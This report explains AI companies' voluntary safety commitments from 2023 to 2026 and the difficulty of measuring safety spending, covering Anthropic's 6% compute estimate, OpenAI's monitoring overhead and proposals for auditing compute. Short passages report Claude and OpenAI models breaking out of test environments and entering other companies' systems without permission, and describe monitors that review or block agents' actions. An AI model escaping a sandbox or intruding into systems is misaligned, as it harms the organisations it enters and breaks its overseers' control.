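# Corporate AI safety spending, voluntary commitments and binding rules

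## What have AI companies promised on safety?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best known in the United States, and China and Europe also have strong developers. These companies do some work on safety. They test new models for dangerous abilities, look for ways users could misuse them, protect them from theft, and study why models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. This work takes money, staff time and computing power that a company could use to improve its products. In 2023 no law set how much of it American developers had to do, and newer laws still leave the amount largely up to them.

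Since 2023 the companies have filled part of that gap with public promises. Governments wrote or brokered the main ones: eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, a set of commitments announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and an accord that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. None of them is legally binding. The wording, which differs a good deal between texts, determines what anyone can later hold a company to.

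### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers called weights, so anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, study and run models, usually counted in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Lawmakers often use training compute to define a frontier model because a company can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. California's law on frontier models, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

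A *safety framework* is a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks centre on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is a report published with a particular model that describes its tests and safeguards.

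A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. A *binding rule* is a duty set by statute or regulation that a public authority or court can enforce. The distinction is slightly blurred in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute. According to the law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the agency has in the past treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as such a practice, so a broken safety promise could in principle lead to a case. The case would be about misleading the public, not about failing to do the safety work. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting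 against it is much harder to accuse of deception.

### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a common list of promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight items under the headings of safety, security and trust:

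1. **Testing.** Companies commit to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Where relevant, the testers give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, bias, and the ability of a model to copy itself.
2. **Information sharing.** Companies work toward exchanging information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each one sets up or joins a forum for shared standards.
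3. **Security of weights.** Companies invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, and give access to unreleased weights only to staff who need it for their jobs.
4. **Outside reports of flaws.** Companies offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. **Marking AI content.** Companies develop watermarks or other records of origin so that users can recognise AI-generated audio and images.
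6. **Public reporting.** Companies publish a report with every significant new public release, covering the model's capabilities, its limits, the uses it is and is not fit for, and the safety tests behind it.
7. **Research on social risks.** Companies prioritise research on harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. **Public benefit.** Companies develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

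Some items are more precise than others. Red-teaming and public reporting are tied to the release of a new model, so an outsider can at least check whether a report was published. The promises to "invest" and "prioritize" are not tied to any public event. The list specifies no amount of money, staff or compute, so a company could meet the research item with a team of three or three hundred. Under the security item, a company promises the same level of protection it already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so its own practice sets the standard.

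Some limits of these commitments are easy to miss. The watermarking commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking tool, so each company decides when it takes effect. It exempts the default voices of AI assistants and does not cover text. In their reports, companies describe their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they think it responsible to publish. The testing and reporting commitments apply to public releases, so a company does not have to report on a model it uses only internally.

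A scope clause narrowed the promises further. In the July text, as DWT quoted it, commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". DWT read this as excluding every model then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing improved models without having to red-team or report on them until it overtook the best system in the industry.

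The September text instead covers models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" that makes the promise. The earlier wording would presumably have required little of the new signatories, which included IBM and Salesforce, since few of them were about to overtake GPT-4. Under the new wording, a company's next flagship model is covered even if competitors already have more powerful ones. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model is still not covered, however many people use it. Neither text provides a way to measure "overall more powerful", so each company decides what it means. The clause does not limit the commitments on information sharing, research on social risks and public benefit, which do not depend on particular models.

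According to the White House document, the companies intended the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The same document describes the commitments as a way to advance a legal regime for generative AI. The clause does not specify which government's regulations would count, so a signatory could argue that a state or European law had ended its commitments. The companies also stated only an intention, which is weaker than agreeing to a fixed term. DWT found no terms in the announcement on how anyone would ensure that the companies complied.

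### The Frontier Model Forum and the G7 code

In July 2023, days after promising to join a forum for shared standards, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Member companies use this industry body to exchange safety research, good practice and information about threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund the Forum and set its direction, and it has no authority to stop a member from releasing a model.

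In October 2023, the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies published an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima Process. Its eleven actions overlap heavily with the White House list, including testing before and after release, public reports, security and marks on AI content. The code addressed developers in general and had no signatories at launch. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' own reports on how they apply the code.

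### The Seoul commitments

Unlike the White House list and the G7 code, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments include a point at which a company has to stop. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, with 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was far more international than the White House one, with a Chinese developer (Zhipu AI), a French one (Mistral AI), two Korean companies and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. A few others, including Nvidia, signed later.

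The central duties form a sequence:

- A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless it reduced them enough, explains how it chose those thresholds, and checks how close its models have come.
- It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
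- It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that greatly raises a beginner's chance of producing a dangerous virus, and its tests show that a new model has reached that level. The company can then filter answers about virology, restrict the model to vetted laboratories, tighten security around the weights, and test again. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may release the model. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, it has promised to hold the model back and, where further training would itself be too risky, to stop development.

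This promise to stop is the strongest in any of the voluntary texts, but it depends on three judgements that the company makes itself: where the threshold lies, whether a model has reached it, and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the company sets the threshold very high, the promise restricts it little. Trusted outsiders, including the company's home government, are supposed to have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", which limits the company's discretion somewhat, but the text sets no minimum threshold and no common test. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

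The signatories also promised to assign internal responsibility and sufficient resources for meeting the commitments, again without giving a figure. They agreed to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as governments. Unlike the White House list, the Seoul text set a deadline. Each of the 16 companies was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Three American developers already had such frameworks.

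### The 2026 White House accord

The Trump administration's text is shorter and has a different aim. On 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and six executives signed a two-page document. The executives were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI, by then part of the rocket company SpaceX). The document circulates under two names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), a news agency story that reproduces most of the text, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed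 in 2023 and in Seoul, did not sign this document.

Each company agreed to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended), both in training and in deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to ensure that models do not hack into or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
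- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems.
- **An independent external auditor.** An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
- **An independent board committee.** A committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with whatever they find.

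The structure resembles the one listed companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Mascellino linked the words about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported test incidents.

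The accord is stronger than the earlier texts in some ways and weaker in others. Under the 2026 accord, an external auditor examines the company, and in particular whether its safety systems work as the company believes they do, whereas the 2023 red-teaming examined a model. Monitoring also begins during training, so it covers models that are never released to the public. But the accord's four layers contain no capability thresholds and no duty to withhold a model. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model in the extreme case, while the accord's signatories promised to fix issues. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to a government. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already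 taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he also compared it to a constitution. The phrase "morally binding" has no legal force. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino noted, and the reported text includes no penalty, complaints procedure or public body with the power to inspect. A company that broke its word would risk its reputation and perhaps its standing with the president. The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the measures whether or not anyone required it. Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters on the day of the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks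 was "still under discussion".

Part of that mechanism followed within a week. Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people and one person to oversee the agreement, Rugaber and colleagues reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its four leaders are Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor. The body has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can make requests of the companies but cannot give them orders. The FTC has its own legal powers, including over deceptive promises, but they do not extend to the task force.

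The accord's text, as reported by Webindia123, sets no deadline for any of the four layers. The companies agreed only to meet "on a regular basis" to update safety standards and best practices. About two months later, task force officials met the six signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the date as 31 December 2026 and reports that the companies set further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Like the accord, these dates depend on the companies keeping their word.

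Separately, an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal framework under which the government reviews frontier models. As of early September, the administration had still not published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to do so and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell what the participating companies have agreed to.

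### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent and most general text is the Dumfries House Principles on AI. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, and confidential talks followed under the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions. The foundation published the principles on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Their themes include service to people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The foundation wrote that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

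Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, counted ten principles and, following the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The foundation's announcement refers only to participants from those companies and Amazon who contributed to the work. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Given the foundation's wording, it is safer to describe the companies as having helped draft the principles than as having signed them.

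The table compares the five texts. "Means of checking" covers only the checks that each text or its sponsors provide for, not those that journalists or researchers have done independently.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Most specific duty | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | July 2023; new version September 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Red-team and publish a report on each major new public model within scope | None; intended to last until regulation on the same issues | No enforcement terms; the companies' own public reports |
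| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | None at launch; open to all developers | Test for risks before and after release and report publicly | None | Companies' own reports, which the OECD has published since 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, with a few later additions | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below them | Safety framework by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Public frameworks; more detail to governments as appropriate |
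| 2026 White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) | Have an independent outsider assess whether safety controls work | None in the reported text; later agreed: auditors by 31 December 2026, other steps in January | External auditor reporting to a board committee; a federal task force without statutory authority |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | No published list; participants from at least six large companies | Broad principles only, such as human accountability | None | None |

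## How much do AI companies spend on safety?

Companies choose how much of their safety spending to disclose. The most informative public number comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute during one week in July 2026. OpenAI has said that a new monitoring system uses about 20% extra compute, but that percentage has a quite different base. Neither number measures safety spending in dollars, and nobody can yet use them to rank the companies.

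### What each measure misses

An outsider could try to count money, staff, compute or published research.

Measuring safety work in money would make salaries, chips and outside contracts comparable, but someone has to decide which costs count as safety. The engineers who build a filter against questions about bioweapons may work in a product team. Companies would employ security staff to guard a model's weights even if nobody worried about catastrophe, because the weights are also trade secrets.

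A safety budget also leaves out the sales a company gives up. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic by listing choices that he said had helped safety and hurt the company commercially. The list, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes aggressive filtering of biology questions, a delay to the company's Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The revenue lost by delaying a model could exceed the cost of a large research team, but it would not appear in any spending figure. Not all of that loss should be credited to safety, though. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI companies, agreed that the choices were costly but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

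Safety staff counts are hard to compare because companies use the word "safety" for very different jobs. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security. Most of that work concerns Meta's social networks, and the total includes people who review posts. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 people at OpenAI still worked on the safety of future, far more capable AI, down from about 30. Because the two counts cover different work, they don't show which company takes AI risk more seriously.

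Headcount also becomes a worse measure of safety effort as companies automate the work. Anthropic runs a system that checks the past actions of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for problems. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. A second system checks actions before the agents take them. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Almost all of this effort would appear in a count of chip-hours rather than a count of employees.

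Machines can record compute use, and Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But Anthropic also said of its own figure that the share of compute used for safety does not directly measure the overall effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher who spends a month thinking about how a model might deceive its testers uses hardly any compute.

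Anyone can count published research without a company's help. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments, lists system cards for new model families, risk reports every three to six months, and two research blogs on dangerous capabilities and alignment. A count of such documents favors companies that publish often. It leaves out internal testing, as well as results that a company withholds because they would help attackers or competitors. A paper also costs much less than a monitoring system that runs all day on thousands of chips.

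### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its compute estimate for 13 to 20 July on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper also measures how much of Anthropic's R&D is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. The total is the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D, which excludes compute used to answer customers' questions.

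Anthropic called its 6% estimate conservative because it excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as a separate pool of compute for running safety classifiers, which screen what users ask and what models answer. If, for example, another 10% of R&D compute went to work that served both purposes, counting that work as safety research would raise the estimate to 16%. Anthropic also chose which of the remaining projects to count as safety, and outsiders can't tell whether that choice was conservative too.

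Two press accounts agree on the 6% but disagree about what a second number from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the R&D that AI itself carries out, which would mean that safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-driven research than of its research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven work of any kind, which would make it unrelated to safety.

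A figure for a single week may not be typical, because AI companies use compute in bursts. A large training run can occupy many chips for weeks. If a company uses 100 units of research compute, six of them for safety, and then finishes a run that took 40, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% even though the safety teams use no more compute than before. A pause in training of the kind OpenAI announced in August 2026 would have the same effect. A yearly average or a series of weekly figures would be much more useful.

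Nobody can convert the 6% into an amount of computing without knowing how much R&D compute Anthropic has. If two companies each gave 6% of their research compute to safety and one had five times as much research compute, it would do five times as much safety computing. Outside estimates of the companies' totals are rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate combines research, training and serving users, and doesn't show how much went to research.

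Anthropic describes these measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor figures like the 6%. It also expects its figures to change if the leading developers agree to slow down together. For now, the estimate is best read as one company's account of one week. It is still more informative than a promise to "prioritize" safety research, because Anthropic can repeat the measurement and readers can see whether the figure rises or falls.

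### OpenAI's 20%

As of August 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI will not bill customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI introduced the system and paused part of its training after some of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

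The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much work the system covers. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute before monitoring and the monitored work took 10 of them, monitoring would add two, or about 2% of the new total of 102. If the monitored work took 30 units, monitoring would add six, or 5.7% of the total. If the system covered everything OpenAI does, monitoring would add 20, or about 17% of the total. This 20% increase is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its compute to safety research.

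OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% don't show that OpenAI does three times as much, because they are shares of different totals and cover different kinds of work. A company with a high score on one measure could have a low score on the other. OpenAI's figure covers the ongoing monitoring of models in operation. Anthropic's covers research and excludes its classifiers, which are its closest customer-side equivalent to OpenAI's monitoring.

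The OpenAI figure gives other developers some idea of how much compute close monitoring requires. Using a fifth more compute on risky work is a real burden for a company that is short of chips.

### Budgets, grants and accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its public share offering, disclosed the company's finances in far more detail than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. His ten main points from the prospectus do not include a figure for safety spending. That is only weak evidence that the document lacks one, but American accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense and do not require it to split out safety.

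Multiplying the $800 billion by 6% would not give a meaningful estimate of safety spending. The $800 billion covers purchases over future years for every purpose, including service to customers, while the 6% describes only research during one week of July.

A company may also describe its safety spending differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, in its prospectus, played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors may see such costs as a drag on profits, so a company has a reason to make them look small in a prospectus. It has the opposite incentive in a report to the public or to lawmakers. Using a single audited definition of safety spending for both audiences would make it harder to tailor the figures to each.

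Google and Meta have published accounts for years, but their R&D totals don't separate AI safety from other research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion of R&D for 2024, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. These sums cover everything the companies develop, including advertising systems, Alphabet's self-driving cars and Meta's headsets. xAI's costs are now part of the accounts of SpaceX, which also builds rockets and runs a satellite network.

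Grants to outside researchers are easier to trace, because recipients usually want people to know about them. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic partners announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. That December, OpenAI and former Google chief Eric Schmidt together offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. These amounts are tiny compared with the sums in Anthropic's prospectus, though grants may have grown since. Even a small grant can sustain a university group for years.

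Companies also support outside work in kind. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it offers free credits to researchers and "may fund" third-party evaluations. The same page gives dollar figures for two programmes: a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, which combines grants, credits and technical help, and an initial $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits. Both fall under the eighth White House commitment, on public benefit, and counting them as safety spending would greatly inflate the total. Credits are also hard to value, because a company can use either the price it charges customers or the cost of providing the computing, and the price may be several times the cost.

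### Where safety work ends

All of these measures are hard to apply because a lot of safety work also makes models more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers worried about AI risk did much to develop it, as a way to make models do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. The technique then helped make ChatGPT a success. OpenAI's spending on the 2022 project could reasonably have been counted as either safety or capability work.

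Newer work is also hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Developers can use a test of whether a model can break into computer networks to identify a danger, but engineers can also try to raise the model's score. Monitoring catches agents that misbehave, but it also lets a company give agents more of its research with less human oversight, which speeds up development of the next model. Research on a model's internal workings may reveal hidden aims or a cheaper way to train models.

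Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that a rule could use to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into making models more capable. The definition has to pass three tests: limiting the work it covers should slow progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape the limit by relabelling projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three, but Westover and Sheffield reject that option because it would leave companies no compute for safety research and would cut off outside access to models. They think such access spreads both power and information about what models can do.

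Westover and Sheffield's proposal therefore deliberately errs toward counting harmless projects as capability work rather than missing projects that speed up AI. It also treats activities that use little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for a limit on progress, but they make the results a poor measure of safety effort, because they leave out mixed projects and, in effect, most safety work that depends more on people than on chips. If the line between safety and capability work proved too hard to enforce, they suggest removing the exemption for narrowly defined safety work. The figures would then no longer include a separate safety share.

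A company that wanted credit for safety would use the opposite convention and count every mixed project as safety. Neither convention is dishonest if the company states it, but comparing figures produced under different conventions can mislead readers. A disclosure with three categories (capability, safety and both) would avoid much of this problem, since readers could work out the lowest and highest possible safety share.

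### A method for publishing compute figures

The most detailed plan for comparable numbers comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the general case, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, sets out a four-step procedure.

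1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry in the database gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. For a research job it also records the owner, the code and datasets, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. For customer use it records the account, the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and whether the output later feeds into training. The log keeps a transcript unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not retain its data.
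2. The company classifies the jobs and adds them up. Because an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one, it first converts everything into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capability work. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spares, downtime and new racks that are not yet in use.
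3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure explains the method, the conversion rates and the likely error, and it describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capability work. Larger projects have a greater chance of selection.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. The exact line matters little to them as long as a company cannot use compute outside this category to speed up its models' progress by much.

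The sample of projects makes misclassification easier to detect. If a company moved a large training experiment into the "other" column, there would be a fair chance that a description of it would be published, and rival researchers could then recognise it. Small, well-disguised projects would be harder to catch.

To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures first in the framework that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with serious liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers internally, for fear of signing something untrue. They say the system could still fail if executives lied, or if staff ran experiments on chips that the log does not cover or drifted towards generous labels without meaning to deceive.

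The proposal is new, and Lifland put his confidence at medium. When they posted the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published relatively quickly because of the urgency and were not very confident in any particular detail. All three also advocate for companies to slow down, and they see the disclosures as the first step, because nobody could verify a limit on capability research without knowing what the chips were doing. The method would still be useful to people who disagree with them about slowing down, since it measures where compute goes regardless of what policy follows.

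### One disclosure, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate the method with an invented company. Capability research takes 64% of its compute, other research 4%, safeguard classifiers that screen for misuse 4%, service to customers 19%, and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% is customer use that the company later feeds back into training. One can calculate at least three safety shares from these figures.

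| What counts as safety | Share of what | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute | 4 ÷ (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | All compute | (4 + 4) ÷ 100 | 8% |

All three figures describe the same company in the same period, yet the highest is twice the lowest. A press officer would probably choose 8% and a critic 4%. The middle figure is close to Anthropic's 6%, and both are shares of research compute, but they count different work. Anthropic estimated its safety research, while the invented company's 4% covers all research that does little for capability, including some that isn't safety work. Westover and Sheffield's scheme, for instance, can place narrow product development, such as work on a feature for one group of customers, outside the capability column. If half of the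 invented company's 4% were product development of this kind, its safety research would be 2% of all compute, or 2.9% of research compute.

Although the 4% may overstate the company's safety effort, it could also understate it, because some of the 64% may be mixed work that makes models safer.

A second version of the example shows how the choice of total affects comparisons over time. The company moves compute away from capability research, which falls to 19% of all compute. Other research and classifiers each rise to 11%, and service to customers grows to 51%. Other research has grown a little less than threefold as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%, but more than sixfold as a share of research compute, from 5.9% to 37%. Most of that second increase comes from the fall in capability research. A company that reported only the research share could double it by cutting capability research,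 without adding any compute to safety. Such a cut might still be good for safety, if slower progress gives researchers more time, but the disclosure should make clear whether safety work grew or capability research shrank.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the same distinction in an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra safety compute from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, a policy that takes compute from customers and gives safety most of it early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results are weak evidence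 about any real company, because the starting probabilities are assumed and the size of the benefit depends on other assumptions about how fast safety research produces results. The model is still useful because it shows that safety's share of research compute is an incomplete measure, since it leaves out the compute used for customers. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed safety share in advance has little downside in most of the cases he tested. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, so this finding depends most on the mixed projects that are hardest to classify.

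Even a careful audit might not establish how much a company spends on safety. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure is too weak to withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could still distinguish a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research from one that spends 19%, but the error would be larger than the entire 4% that the invented company devotes to other research.

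## Why might a company spend too little on safety?

There are economic reasons to expect a company left to itself to do less safety work than the public would want. The company pays for all of that work but bears only part of the harm from an accident. Time spent on safety may also let a rival reach the market first.

### Who pays for an accident

When a decision imposes a cost on people who had no part in it, economists call that cost an *externality*. Pollution is the textbook case. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, some of the cost fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

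Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of extra testing costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. On average the testing prevents $20 million of harm, so it is worth doing. But if the developer would pay only 30% of the damage, the testing saves it just $6 million, and a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. It would run the tests only if it expected to pay more than half of the damage. Even a monopolist would have this incentive, since the example doesn't involve competition.

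Delay also harms people outside the company. If a model would speed up medical research, patients would benefit from its earlier release, but the developer would not collect the full value of an earlier cure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The claim that companies are too careless therefore depends on a judgement that the possible accidents are large compared with the benefit of having a model some months sooner. That judgement is easier to defend for irreversible accidents.

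### The race model

Competition adds a separate problem. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. They assumed the following:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
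- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival's working AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Since precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team gains little by being reckless when *µ* is 10, but when *µ* is 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on how reckless each team is.

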